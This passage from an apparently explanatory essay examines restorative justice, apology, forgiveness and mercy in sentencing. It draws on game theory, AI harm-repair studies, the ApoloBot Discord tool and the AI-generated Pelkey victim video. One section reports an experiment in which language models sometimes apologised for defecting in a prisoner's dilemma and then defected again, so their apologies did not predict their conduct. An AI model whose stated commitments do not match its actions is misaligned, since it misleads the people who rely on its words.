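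On average, offenders assigned to a conference committed less crime than those who went only through the ordinary process. Sherman and colleagues call the reduction modest but highly cost-effective. In the seven British trials, the crimes prevented would have cost between 3.7 and 8.1 times as much as the conferences did. The offenders had consented to take part in a conference, so the results apply to people like Mara who are willing to meet their victim, and do not show what would happen if courts sent every offender to one.

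A later trial in San Francisco produced a much larger effect. Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog (2024), in *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?*, studied 143 young people aged 13 to 17 who faced charges of medium severity, such as burglary or assault. Between October 2013 and May 2019, they were randomly assigned to ordinary prosecution or to a programme called Make-it-Right, in which a conference leads to a formal agreement to make amends. According to California Policy Lab's *San Francisco Juvenile Restorative Justice Program Reduces Probability of Rearrest*, the police rearrested 24 per cent of the Make-it-Right group within six months, compared with 43 per cent of the group assigned to prosecution. Shem-Tov and colleagues found that the reduction lasted for at least four years.

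The 19-point difference is large but imprecise. With 143 people, the margin of error is at least 15 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a few points to more than thirty. In a supplement to the paper, Shem-Tov and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and argue that the usual worries about small experiments do not apply here. The experiment also tested only one programme for teenagers in one city, so its result may not hold for adults elsewhere. California Policy Lab's *Impacts of the Make-it-Right Program on Recidivism* (2022) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding no effect and a few finding small increases in reoffending.

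Convictions and arrests are poor measures of repair because they don't show whether the offender made amends to the victim. If Mara pays Tom in full and answers all his questions, she still counts as a failure if the police later arrest her for shoplifting. Zehr and Gohar expect conferences to reduce reoffending but regard this as a by-product. They would hold the conferences anyway, because they think victims' needs deserve attention whether or not the offender reforms.

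The Campbell review also measured outcomes for victims, which come closer to measuring repair. Strang and colleagues found that victims who had a conference were more likely to receive an apology and to think it sincere, were less likely to want revenge, and had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Fewer symptoms are a direct sign that some of the harm has healed. The victims were also more satisfied with how officials handled their cases, but this is weaker evidence, because Tom could be pleased with a kind facilitator and never be repaid. Other useful measures would be the share of the promised payments that victims received and how many of their questions the offender answered.

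If a program decided which cases to send to a conference, its choices would depend heavily on the measure it used. If it aimed to reduce arrests, it would choose the offenders whom a conference was most likely to change, and Tom's wish to meet Mara would not affect its choice. Some existing schemes already have similar aims. RAND (2025) evaluated another San Francisco scheme, Neighborhood Court, in a randomised trial. The scheme's four goals, none of which mentions the victim, are to resolve cases efficiently, find solutions driven by the community, reduce the burden on criminal courts and reduce reoffending.

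### When victims want different things

Ines committed a burglary just like Mara's and has the same record. Suppose her victim is furious and wants her to do 200 hours of work as well as repay him. Tom has asked Mara for three Saturdays, or about 24 hours. If both agreements stand, two equally guilty people bear very different burdens because they happened to burgle different men. A retributivist will object that this violates ordinal proportionality.

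Part of the difference may be justified. Zehr and Gohar base obligations on harm and need, and if Ines's victim lost more, she should repay more. But his temper is not a harm she caused, and it could easily account for most of the 200 hours.

Some advocates, such as the criminologist Lode Walgrave, would deny that proportionality applies, because repairing harm is not punishment. Walgrave defines punishment as the intentional infliction of suffering, and a court that orders someone to do repair work intends the repair, not any suffering it causes. Antony Duff, by contrast, thinks that restorative punishment should be painful, because hard treatment is necessary to communicate the censure that offenders deserve.

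In *Restorative Punishment*, a commentary critical of both, van Stokkom agrees with Walgrave that suffering tends to turn an offender's attention to his own troubles and away from what he did. But he argues that an imposed duty to make amends is still a punishment, because it uses power to restrict someone's freedom. This seems right, since two hundred hours take up the same amount of Ines's life whatever anyone intended. She agreed to them, but if the alternative was prison, her agreement does not show that the terms were fair.

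A more practical reply is for the court to set limits. For a burglary like theirs, it could allow any agreement that involved between 20 and 80 hours of work in addition to restitution. Mara's 24 hours would stand, and Ines would do at most 80. A program can easily enforce these limits and leave everything within them to the people at the meeting.

Limits reduce the inequality but do not remove it, since Ines may still work more than three times as long as Mara. If the ranges for different crimes overlap, the less serious crime can also receive more hours. With a range of 0 to 30 hours for shoplifting, a shoplifter could get 30 hours and a burglar 20. To prevent this, the court has to set ranges that do not overlap, which makes each of them narrower. Narrowing them further would bring Mara's and Ines's hours closer together, but once the range shrinks to a single number, the court has set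 the sentence and the victim has nothing left to decide.

The upper limit is easier to defend than the lower one. It protects Ines from an angry victim, just as negative retributivism protects an offender from a court that wants to prevent crime. The lower limit would force Tom to accept more from Mara than he wants. The best argument for it is that the burglary wronged the public as well as Tom, so he cannot waive the whole response for everyone. Zehr and Gohar accept that crime has this public side, and that the legal system may have to remain as a backup. In an earlier book, Zehr treated restoration as the opposite of retribution, but he no longer does.

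### Harm done by AI systems

Computers can also cause harm that someone has to repair. Suppose a data error leads a risk program to label Mara high-risk, and a judge who relies on the label sends her to jail. Six weeks later someone finds the mistake and the judge releases her. By then she has lost her job, and her brother has spent those weeks with strangers.

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, looked at what people do after such failures. They took 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. From a sample of 200, they developed a list of ten responses grouped under four goals: acknowledging the harm, establishing who is responsible, providing a remedy, and reforming the system or the rules. They used a language model to find these responses in the whole collection. Seven of the ten appear here.

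| Response | Incidents (of 1,060) |
|---|---|
| Those responsible make a public statement | 541 |
| Someone investigates | 357 |
| Someone takes legal action | 176 |
| Those responsible face a fine, prosecution, dismissal or similar penalty | 114 |
| The developer changes the system's design | 112 |
| The people harmed receive compensation | 65 |
| The company permanently withdraws the product or feature | 47 |

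The most common response is a public statement, which for Xiao and colleagues includes denials and justifications. They report some form of remedy in 15 per cent of incidents, but they count penalties as remedies. When Sweden's privacy authority fined the police for using facial recognition without proper authorisation, the fine did not compensate anyone the police had scanned. They report compensation for the people harmed in only 6 per cent of incidents. In one of these, a Milan court awarded an entrepreneur €3,800 because Google's autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation.

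These figures are approximate. The collection relies mostly on news reports, so it will miss private settlements. The language model agreed with human coders on 87 per cent of the responses they checked. That is accurate enough to show that statements are far more common than payments, but a modest number of errors could considerably change a count as small as 65. The study also found that affected people appeared mainly as protesters or plaintiffs and seldom had a say in the outcome. Christie made a similar complaint about the treatment of victims in criminal courts.

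Wong and Rieder (2025), in *When Algorithms Fail*, argue that correcting a decision and withdrawing the system are not enough. Their example is the grading algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used in 2020 after the pandemic stopped exams. Officials abandoned the algorithm's grades after protests. Students in Bangladesh who were taking British qualifications had received grades from it too, and Wong and Rieder describe lasting effects on them and their teachers. Drawing on the philosopher Margaret Walker, they propose six parts of what she calls moral repair:

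1. Identify the people responsible, including those who authorised the system, and hold them to account.
2. Have them acknowledge and address the harm, with compensation, apologies and assurances that it will not happen again.
3. Reaffirm the moral standards that the system violated, or establish them if they were missing.
4. Restore people's confidence that others will respect those standards.
5. Rebuild reasonable hope that those who uphold the standards are worthy of trust.
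6. Reconnect the wrongdoers and the people they harmed, as far as that is possible.

For Mara, a program could help with the second part by calculating her six weeks of lost wages and tracing every other file that contained the same error. The last three parts depend on what she comes to believe about the people who run the court, and she would have good reason to wait and see how they behave.

Canato (2025), in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that so many people help to build and use an AI system that it is often impossible to hold any one of them liable for what it does. This is partly why she recommends restorative justice, which relies on dialogue and shared responsibility and does not need a conviction. But a restorative meeting usually requires a wrongdoer who admits some responsibility, and if nobody is clearly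 to blame, everyone invited can refuse to admit any. Her proposal therefore works only if some people accept a share of the responsibility or the law has assigned it to them in advance.

The meeting in Mara's case would have to include someone from the company that sold the program, the official who bought it and the judge who relied on it. The program's logs might show how the error happened, which would answer one of Mara's questions. The people at the meeting would have to provide the wages and the apology.

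## Apology, remorse and forgiveness

The agreement between Mara and Tom can set what she pays and how many hours she works. It could also require her to write him an apology, but Tom could not tell from the letter alone whether she meant it, and the agreement could not make him forgive her.

### What each act requires

To apologise, Mara has to say what she did, admit that it was wrong and that she is to blame, express regret, and commit to not doing it again and to putting right what she can. If she says "I'm sorry you lost your watch", she expresses regret without admitting anything. If she says "I'm sorry, but I needed the money", she takes back part of the admission. She also has to say it to Tom, because saying it to her aunt would only be a confession.

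A language model could check a draft for most of these parts or write the letter itself. Mara can still apologize in words she didn't write if she means them, as people do with printed cards and statements drafted by lawyers. But only Mara can make the commitment, and Tom learns more about her from a letter that took her an evening than from one that took ten seconds.

A sincere apology expresses remorse, which other people can only infer. Remorse is pain at having done wrong, which is different from regret at being caught.

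Many philosophers, following the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, describe forgiveness as overcoming resentment towards someone while still believing she did wrong. This definition distinguishes forgiveness from excuse and mercy.

| | Is Mara to blame? | What changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | No, or less than it seemed | The judgment of her act | Anyone who knows the facts |
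| Forgiveness | Yes | Tom's attitude to her | Usually only Tom |
| Mercy | Yes | Her punishment | Whoever has the power to punish her |

If Mara had believed the laptop was hers, Tom would have nothing to forgive. She knew it was his, so he can forgive her, and he can do so while still thinking she should go to prison. A judge can also spare her prison while Tom is still furious. Tom's sister can forgive Mara for the worry the burglary caused her, but not for what Mara did to Tom.

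Philosophers disagree about whether Tom should wait for an apology before forgiving Mara. If he forgives her while she still sees nothing wrong in the burglary, he may seem to accept her view of it. But waiting lets Mara decide how long he stays angry, and people do forgive wrongdoers who have died or never apologise.

### When forgiving pays

Game theorists have a much simpler notion of forgiveness, which they can put into a formula. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

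When the same two players meet repeatedly, one well-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two take turns retaliating until another accident happens, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

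Generous tit-for-tat, which the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made well known in 1992, cooperates after a defection with probability q. A higher q ends feuds sooner but makes the player easier to exploit. The best q is therefore the highest at which neither of these plans beats steady cooperation:

1. *Defect once, then cooperate.* The defector gains T − R. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the defector then gets S instead of R. The expected loss is (1 − q)(R − S), which is at least as large as the gain if q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).
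2. *Defect every time.* The generous player cooperates with probability q, so the defector averages qT + (1 − q)P. This is no more than R if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

Both conditions have to hold, so

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

With these payoffs, the first term is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2. A generous player should therefore forgive one defection in three. After an accident, two such players retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives. If T falls from 5 to 4, both terms become 2/3, because a player can safely forgive more often when defecting gains less.

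Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, without distinguishing accidents from deliberate cheating. An apology might help to distinguish them, but only if cheats cannot use it too. Martinez-Vaquero, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts modelled this in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015). Their players can agree to cooperate before a repeated prisoner's dilemma begins, but they sometimes defect by mistake. Strategies that earn more become more common over time. Without apologies, the successful players take revenge for a broken agreement by defecting in the remaining rounds. Cooperation rises further, even when mistakes are frequent, if players can preserve the agreement by giving up some of their earnings as an apology. The amount they give up must exceed a certain threshold for this to work.

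A simplified calculation shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose a player defects in every round, gives the other player c as an apology, and is always forgiven. She earns 5 − c per round, compared with 3 for cooperating. If c is 1, she earns 4, so she gains by defecting and apologising. If c is 2.5, she earns 2.5 and would do better to cooperate. The threshold is T − R, or 2. An honest player who defects by mistake will still give more than that to keep the agreement, because if ten rounds remain and the alternative is mutual defection, she would otherwise lose 2 per round, or 20 in total.

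In these models, leniency is advantageous when mistakes happen, the relationship will continue and the losses from cheating exceed the gains. But the models equate forgiving with cooperating again. Tom might greet Mara on the stairs for years without forgiving her, or forgive her and still change his lock. If he were about to move to another country, the models would give him no reason to forgive her, though he might have one. In the model of apology, it also doesn't matter whether the player who pays is sorry.

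### Apologies between language models

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether language models cooperate after they apologise. Four models each played a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. The researchers told each copy how the previous round had gone and asked whether it wanted to apologise. Both copies then saw each other's messages and chose their next move. These are the rates of cooperation after a model had apologised for defecting against a copy that cooperated:

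| Model | The model that apologised | The copy it had defected against |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 nearly always kept the commitment their apologies implied, but the other copy often defected anyway. Claude cooperated in 73 per cent of these games after apologising and in 41 per cent when it had not. Mistral's apologies were much less informative. After both copies had defected, it cooperated 49 per cent of the time if it apologised and 94 per cent if it did not. It also apologised when the other copy had cheated it. In the 30 such games with no earlier history, both copies apologised and then both defected.

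The reasons the models gave for apologising were no more reliable. When a model said it was apologising to repair trust after it alone had defected, the game ended in mutual cooperation about 74 per cent of the time for Claude and about 23 per cent for Mistral.

In a second experiment, a model could add compensation to its apology by taking on some of the other copy's penalty points. After one copy had defected alone, compensated apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini led to mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral did not. This is only a weak test of the theory of costly apology. The experiment ended with the next move, so the compensation had no later consequences and unsuccessful strategies could not die out. The models were also apologising for moves the researchers had assigned them. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a language model's apology as a prediction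 of its behaviour.

### Remorse at sentencing

In many courts a defendant who seems sorry can get a shorter sentence. Judges look at what she says, how she looks and sounds, whether she pleaded guilty and whether she has tried to make amends. In *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016), the legal scholar Susan Bandes finds no evidence that anyone can evaluate remorse accurately in a courtroom, and concludes that a defendant's race can distort the evaluation.

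Research on lying also suggests that judges would struggle to recognise false remorse. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly judge whether someone is lying about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Suppose judges do equally well with remorse, and that 100 burglars all claim to be sorry but only 50 are. A judge who is right 54 per cent of the time about each group will believe 27 of the sincere burglars and 23 of the insincere ones. The probability that a burglar she believes is sorry is therefore only 54 per cent, up from 50 per cent before she judged him.

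To detect remorse from faces and voices, a program would have to learn from recordings of people known to be remorseful or not. Courts have only judges' impressions of remorse, and a program trained on those would learn to predict which defendants seem sorry to judges.

Observable conduct seems a better guide to remorse, but it can stop being one when defendants know that it affects their sentences. Suppose that 50 of 100 burglars are remorseful, and that 40 of them and 10 of the others would write to their victims without any reward. Four out of five letters would then come from a remorseful burglar. If the court publishes a rule that takes three months off a sentence for a letter, all 100 will write one, and the letters will no longer show who is remorseful. None of them has to lie to the court, since the rule rewards the letter itself.

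Making a sign of remorse harder to give helps only if the burden outweighs the reward for unrepentant people but not for remorseful ones. Repaying Tom $900 before the sentencing hearing might meet this condition, but rewarding repayment would also favour burglars with savings. Unlike tears, repayment gives Tom his money back even if Mara isn't sorry.

The American federal guidelines largely avoid the problem by rewarding an admission of guilt, which lowered the bottom of Mara's range by nine months. A court can verify an admission much more easily than a feeling. But a burglar who regrets nothing can get the reduction by admitting the facts, while an innocent person whom a jury has convicted can get credit for remorse only by lying.

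Retributivists can ignore later remorse if they think it does not alter desert, but if they think it does, they need an input that nobody can measure well. A consequentialist does not have to know whether Mara is really sorry, as long as how she behaves helps to predict whether she will steal again.

### ApoloBot

Doan and Seering (2025), in *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools*, describe a program that handles apologies without judging them. ApoloBot works on Discord, a platform where volunteer moderators run online communities and can mute members who misbehave. It is a small-scale version of the restorative conference, and works like this:

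1. A moderator mutes the offender with a command that names the offender and the victim.
2. ApoloBot asks the victim privately whether he wants an apology. If he does, he writes what he would like the offender to address.
3. ApoloBot tells the offender that a suitable apology can end the mute early, and she may write one.
4. The moderator reads it and decides whether to pass it on.
5. If the victim accepts it, the moderator can lift the mute.

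If anyone refuses or time runs out, the mute continues. People therefore make every decision that depends on sincerity or forgiveness, and the program only carries messages and tracks the case.

Doan and Seering interviewed 16 moderators. Six of them installed ApoloBot for four weeks, but only two found a case to use it on. One of these two, who ran a gaming community of a few hundred members, said that people went back to normal with each other after an apology but tended to stay hostile after an ordinary mute. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is one moderator's impression, members who agree to apologise may already have wanted to make up, and Doan and Seering did not interview any victims or offenders.

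The moderators thought the tool would suit jokes that had gone wrong and criticism that had turned into insults, but not threats or scams. Some expected members of hostile gaming communities to treat apologies as a joke. One worried that victims might write a heartfelt request and never get an answer. Another, from a very large community, objected that different moderators would judge the same apology differently, which is also a problem for courts that reward remorse.

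ApoloBot also rewards apologies, because a muted offender who wants to speak again has a reason to write one whether or not she is sorry. The victim knows this, so he learns less from her apology than he would from one that earned her nothing. Lifting the mute regardless of the victim's decision would remove part of the incentive, but also his say in the outcome. Doan and Seering suggest letting offenders revise their apologies after feedback. That could help someone who is sorry but writes badly, though it would equally help someone who is not sorry learn which apologies get accepted.

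### The Pelkey statement

A victim's forgiveness can affect a sentence too. It was one of the facts in the case of Deng, the man who sold timber he did not own. According to the Cato Institute, the American judge Stephanos Bibas has cited studies in which people generally thought forgiveness was relevant to sentencing. A rule that courts must consider forgiveness would give offenders a reason to pressure victims, and it would not settle what to do when the victim is dead.

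In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, an unarmed 37-year-old army veteran, during a road-rage confrontation near Phoenix, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, reports that nearly 50 people wrote to the court about Pelkey and ten spoke at the sentencing on 1 May 2025. The statements ended with a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey addressed Horcasitas, using words written by Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales. The likeness introduced itself as an AI recreation, told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and said, "I believe in forgiveness, and a God who forgives."

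The judge, Todd Lang, said that he "loved that AI" and that it felt genuine. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that he thought Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas reflects the character I heard about today". He then imposed ten and a half years for the manslaughter, the maximum available. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

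The judge heard a message of forgiveness and then gave Horcasitas a longer sentence than the prosecutors wanted. The two are compatible, because forgiving someone does not commit anyone to punishing him less. The message may even have counted against Horcasitas, because the death of a man who forgives his killer may seem a greater loss. Nobody can tell from the judge's remarks whether it did.

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his sentence. His lawyer had argued that the video did not disclose who wrote the words, that nobody had shown they reflected Pelkey's views, and that it carried more authority than a relative reading them aloud. The prosecution replied that Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. The three judges found the video unreliable because it showed thoughts "created from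 the imaginings of the victim's sister". They accepted that the record does not show exactly how the video affected the sentence, but had no doubt it played a role. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that by the end of October, prosecutors were taking the case to the state's Supreme Court.

The video does not seem to have expressed anyone's forgiveness. Pelkey was the person with the standing to forgive his own killing, but he never saw the script and could not agree to it. The program that animated his face had suffered no wrong and had no resentment to overcome. Wales could have forgiven Horcasitas for taking her brother from her, but she has said she was not ready to.

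The most plausible defence of the video is that it gave evidence of Pelkey's character. Wales may well have been right that he would have forgiven Horcasitas, and a court could reasonably listen to her to learn what sort of man had died. But a judge can weigh the claim "my brother would have forgiven you" against what else he has heard, whereas "I forgive you", in a copy of Pelkey's voice, presents the same guess as something Pelkey did. The opening disclosure that AI had made the likeness did not solve this, because it didn't cover where the opinions came from.

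The answer might be different if Pelkey had recorded a message before his death forgiving anyone who might kill him. Playing it would at least convey an attitude he had held, although he could not have known whom he was forgiving or for what. Wales has told reporters that she is prepared to read the words from the video herself if there is a new hearing.

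## Mercy as less than is deserved

Unlike Tom's forgiveness, mercy would change Mara's sentence. Suppose again that she deserves six months, but the judge feels sorry for her and gives her three. If justice means giving people what they deserve, the judge seems to have acted unjustly, though in her favour.

### Anselm's puzzle

In *Proslogion*, the medieval theologian Anselm asked how a perfectly just God could spare wicked people who deserve eternal death. He reasoned that nobody ought to do what is not just, so if sparing the wicked is not just, God ought not to spare them.

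Anselm answered that God is just when he punishes the wicked, because this fits what they deserve, and also when he spares them, because sparing them fits his goodness. *Anselm on divine justice and mercy* (2018) gives a sympathetic account of this answer but concludes that it leaves important questions open. An obvious one is why God spares some of the wicked and not others, which Anselm thought nobody could understand.

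A human judge cannot justify mercy by appealing to her own goodness. If she spares Mara but not Ines, who committed an identical burglary, Ines will want a reason for the difference.

In *Uncompromising Mercy*, Bell (2008) restates the puzzle as a dilemma for courts. If mercy gives an offender less punishment than justice requires, it is unjust. If justice calls for the lighter sentence, the judge who gives it is simply being just, and calling it mercy adds nothing.

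### Murphy's answer

Jeffrie Murphy thinks judges should not show mercy. Perry sets out Murphy's reasoning in *Mercy*, a draft he later revised heavily. A creditor can forgive a debt because he has a right to the money and can waive that right. A judge, however, has a duty to impose just sentences, and she cannot waive that duty. If she shortens Mara's sentence because this burglary was less serious than most, she is doing her duty, and a judge who ignored such details would lack a sense of justice rather than mercy. If she shortens it further out of pity, she gives way to what Murphy calls "morally dangerous sentimentality".

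*Mercy in Context* gives a harder example, in which a murderer faces a mandatory sentence of fifty years. Her lawyer asks for a shorter sentence because she once won an army medal for bravery, though the medal has no bearing on the murder. The legal scholar Dan Markel would refuse, because a reduction would treat other murderers unequally and diminish the moral standing of the victim. Martha Nussbaum would take the request seriously, because it brings out a part of the defendant's life that the law ignores. They agree about the facts and what the law requires, so further evidence could not settle their disagreement.

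Perry has three objections to Murphy. The first is that, on Murphy's account, nobody could recognise an act of mercy without first working out what the offender deserved, and people seldom agree about that. The second is that a pirate who spares his captive can be merciful even though he never had a right to kill him. The third is that people have called pardons mercy even when they were just. Between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, the English death penalty grew to cover more than 300 offences, and the Crown granted such pardons to many people for whom death was too severe.

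Murphy could answer the last objection by saying that people used the word loosely. The first objection is a serious problem for a programmer, because to pick out the merciful sentences in a set of court records, a program would have to compare each sentence with the deserved one, which the records do not contain.

### Equity and the story of a life

Equity means correcting a general rule where it gives an unjust result in a particular case, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. Suppose a statute sets six months for every burglary of a home, and Mara had broken in to get warm on a freezing night. Six months would then be more than she deserved, and an equitable judge might give her two weeks. Bell distinguishes equity, which gives a person exactly what she deserves once the judge has considered every detail, from mercy, which gives her less. Bell quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote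 that mercy stops short of a penalty the offender could deservedly have received.

Nussbaum brings the two closer together. According to *Mercy in Context*, she compares mercy to the Greek idea of *epieikeia*, which combines sensitivity to every detail of a person's situation with an inclination to be lenient. She wants judges to look at a defendant as readers look at a character in a novel. Such a judge would learn what Mara gave up to raise her brother and how they were living before the burglary.

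The story might show that Mara was less to blame than her file suggests. She would then deserve a shorter sentence, as a matter of equity. Or it might make the judge care what happened to her without making her any less to blame. A shorter sentence would then be mercy. A judge moved by the story may not be able to tell which has happened.

The philosopher Claudia Card tried to remove the conflict by arguing that an offender can deserve mercy. Bell objects that this leaves only a superficial difference between mercy and equity. If Mara deserved mercy, a judge who gave her the full six months would have given her more than she deserved.

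In *Mercy*, Tasioulas (2003) describes mercy as a form of charity towards wrongdoers that justifies punishing them less than they deserve. As Bell explains his view, the law usually allows a range of sentences, and a judge can choose the lenient end if she has a good reason. Mara's federal range was 15 to 21 months. If she deserved 21 and the judge gave her 15, the sentence would fall short of retributive justice but stay within the law. Mara would still deserve 21 months, but the judge would have a reason not to impose them.

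Bell likes this answer but doubts some of the reasons Tasioulas offers. One is that the offender faced unusual obstacles to doing right, but such obstacles make her less culpable, so taking them into account is a matter of equity. Another is that she has already suffered a great deal from her own crime. Bell imagines a father who forgets to check his smoke detectors and loses his wife and children in a fire. He has already suffered more than he deserves for his negligence, so a judge who adds no punishment is only being just.

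Bell proposes that the state should show mercy when it shares liability for what the offender went through. In 1984, at 19, David Woods robbed a 77-year-old man in Indiana and stabbed him to death. His mother had kept the refrigerator locked and rewarded her children with food when they stole for her. The state took him away from her when he was 14 and then moved him through a series of inadequate foster homes. It executed him in 2007. Bell thinks a court can show mercy to someone like Woods and still hold that he deserves severe punishment.

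This is a more convincing reason than pity alone, but it raises the dilemma again. If the state failed Woods so badly that it ought to be lenient, leniency seems to be something it owes him.

### Duff's answer

Duff, in *The Intrusion of Mercy*, accepts that mercy conflicts with criminal justice and thinks a judge should sometimes show it anyway. He sets equity aside and concentrates on cases with four features:

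1. The judge has the authority to impose the punishment and the discretion to reduce it.
2. By the law's own standards, the offender fully deserves the punishment.
3. The judge reduces it out of concern for the offender, not to save money or help somebody else.
4. Another offender who deserves the same punishment may get all of it, and has no grounds for complaint.

Duff sees punishment as a way of communicating with offenders to make them attend to the wrong they did, which explains his example of a friend whose spouse has just died. The friend should be thinking about the person he has lost, and Duff calls it "callously inhuman" to expect him to think about his wrongdoing instead. An offender's suffering must be in proportion to the wrong to justify setting it aside. A burglary at a friend's home is enough to make you drop a complaint about a missed dinner, but some wrongs are so serious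 that no suffering could justify setting them aside.

On this account, a judge would have a strong reason to be merciful if Mara's brother had died the week before the hearing. The reason would be much weaker if he were alive and she were worried about him, because she could still think about what she did to Tom.

The judge's reason comes from outside the criminal law, so she goes beyond her role when she acts on it. Duff thinks this is sometimes right, though it should be rare in a decent legal system. He therefore answers Anselm that a merciful judge does fall short of penal justice, but that penal justice is only one of the things she has to care about. Duff says Ines has no complaint because the judge had a good reason to spare Mara, but Ines could reply that the judge was legally required to ignore that reason.

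### Perry's answer

Perry takes an example of mercy from outside the courtroom. In 1999, a Texas court convicted Sharanda Jones of conspiring to distribute cocaine. It was her first offence and involved no violence, but the judge sentenced her to life without parole. President Obama cut the sentence to 16 years in 2015 because he thought the punishment did not fit the crime.

The rule fitted Jones's case badly, so by Perry's own definition Obama acted equitably. In a shorter comment, Perry argues that judges should do justice according to law, but that governments should sometimes use the power of mercy in this way, to correct laws that cover too much, and that they do "true justice" when they use it. In *The Pardon Paradox*, Perry (2019) adds that a power to set the law aside should belong to a branch of government other than the courts.

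But Perry denies that a lenient sentence is mercy just because it is equitable. If Jones's judge had given her 16 years in the first place, he would only have been doing his job. Perry argues that to be merciful, you must have someone at your mercy, so that nobody else can effectively control what you do with her. You must also have intended to treat her harshly, changed your mind, and then acted to spare her harm. A judge normally fails the first test, because an appeal court can correct the sentence. On this view, nothing Mara's judge does for her is mercy. A pardon comes closer, though an official who has never heard of Mara cannot have intended to treat her harshly.

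### Markosian's definition

*Two Puzzles About Mercy* (Markosian, 2013) notes that philosophers disagree sharply about which examples count as mercy. In one, a Nazi doctor whose job is to torture children feels compassion for one child and lets her go. Some philosophers think this is obviously mercy, but Markosian thinks it isn't, because the doctor had no right to torture anyone.

Most definitions require the merciful person to act out of compassion and to have been able to treat the other person more harshly. Markosian argues that the disagreement is about what "able" means. If the law must have allowed the harsher treatment, a law permitting murder would make everyone who refrained from it merciful. If the harsher treatment must have been morally right, mercy could never be a duty, although many people think Shylock ought to have shown mercy to Antonio in *The Merchant of Venice*.

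Markosian's solution requires both the harsher and the milder act to be permissible by whatever standard is relevant to the conversation. A judge who can give a thief anything from five to ten years, and who chooses five out of compassion, is merciful by the standard lawyers use when discussing the case. If ten years would have been morally wrong, people discussing her as a moral example should say that she was not merciful. This also answers Anselm, because a sentence can be merciful by the legal standard and still be exactly what the thief deserves.

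Markosian's account may be a good description of how people talk, but it leaves a programmer's main choice open because Markosian has no general theory of when each standard is relevant.

### Why a judge might spare Mara

Whether a shorter sentence for Mara is justice, equity or mercy depends on the judge's reason. Here are five reasons for giving her three months instead of six.

| Reason | What the shorter sentence is |
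|---|---|
| Years of bringing up her brother alone had worn her down, so she was less to blame | Equity, because she deserves less than six months |
| Prison is twice as hard for her as for most people, because it separates her from him | Justice, because three months punish her as much as six would punish someone else |
| The law lists the care of a child as a ground for a lower sentence | Justice, because she has a claim to the reduction |
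| Her brother would have to live with strangers | Concern for him |
| The judge cares what becomes of Mara | Mercy |

The fourth reason is the one people are most likely to have in mind, and it is the hardest to classify. The boy has done nothing wrong, so he deserves no punishment that the judge could reduce. Sparing him is a matter of justice or kindness. Markosian thinks that leniency out of concern for a third party may be mercy to that person but not to the offender, and Duff leaves such cases out.

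Perry is less strict. In 1346, Edward III of England laid siege to Calais. When the city surrendered, he ordered the execution of six leading citizens, then spared them because his wife begged him to. He cared about her and not about them, but Perry counts this as mercy because he intended to spare them. Perry contrasts Edward with a swordsman who has his opponent at his mercy but spares him only by accident, running off because he has left his child in the car.

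Mara's case could resemble either example, depending on the judge's reason for leniency. If her brother pleads for her and the judge relents for his sake, she is like the citizens of Calais. If the judge merely needs an adult in the flat to look after a 12-year-old, the benefit to Mara is as accidental as the opponent's. Her sentence is three months in both cases, and a court file that recorded "sole carer of a child" would not show which reason the judge had.

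### How a rule turns mercy into a claim

A program needs a condition for leniency. Suppose the court tells it to halve the sentence of any burglar who is the only carer of a child. Mara qualifies and gets three months. If the program gave her six by mistake, her lawyer could point to the instruction and demand the reduction. So could the lawyer of every other carer. The general argument is:

1. Mercy is leniency towards someone who has no claim to it.
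2. A program is lenient when a case meets a condition that the court has adopted.
3. Anyone who meets a condition that the court has adopted has a claim to the leniency attached to it.
4. So a program's leniency is never mercy.

Many writers accept the first premise. For example, *Should We Be Merciful to the Merciless* (Menashe, 2021) defends mercy in sentencing but denies that a convicted person has a right to it. Markosian offers a possible counterexample, in which a judge takes a bribe from a defendant, regrets it, gives the money to charity and resolves to ignore the deal. She then gives him the lightest sentence anyway, out of compassion. The defendant had a claim of sorts, since he had paid, but Markosian still thinks the judge was merciful. Even if Markosian is right, the example doesn't help the program. The judge was merciful because she acted out of compassion and not on the defendant's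 claim, whereas the program acts only on the condition.

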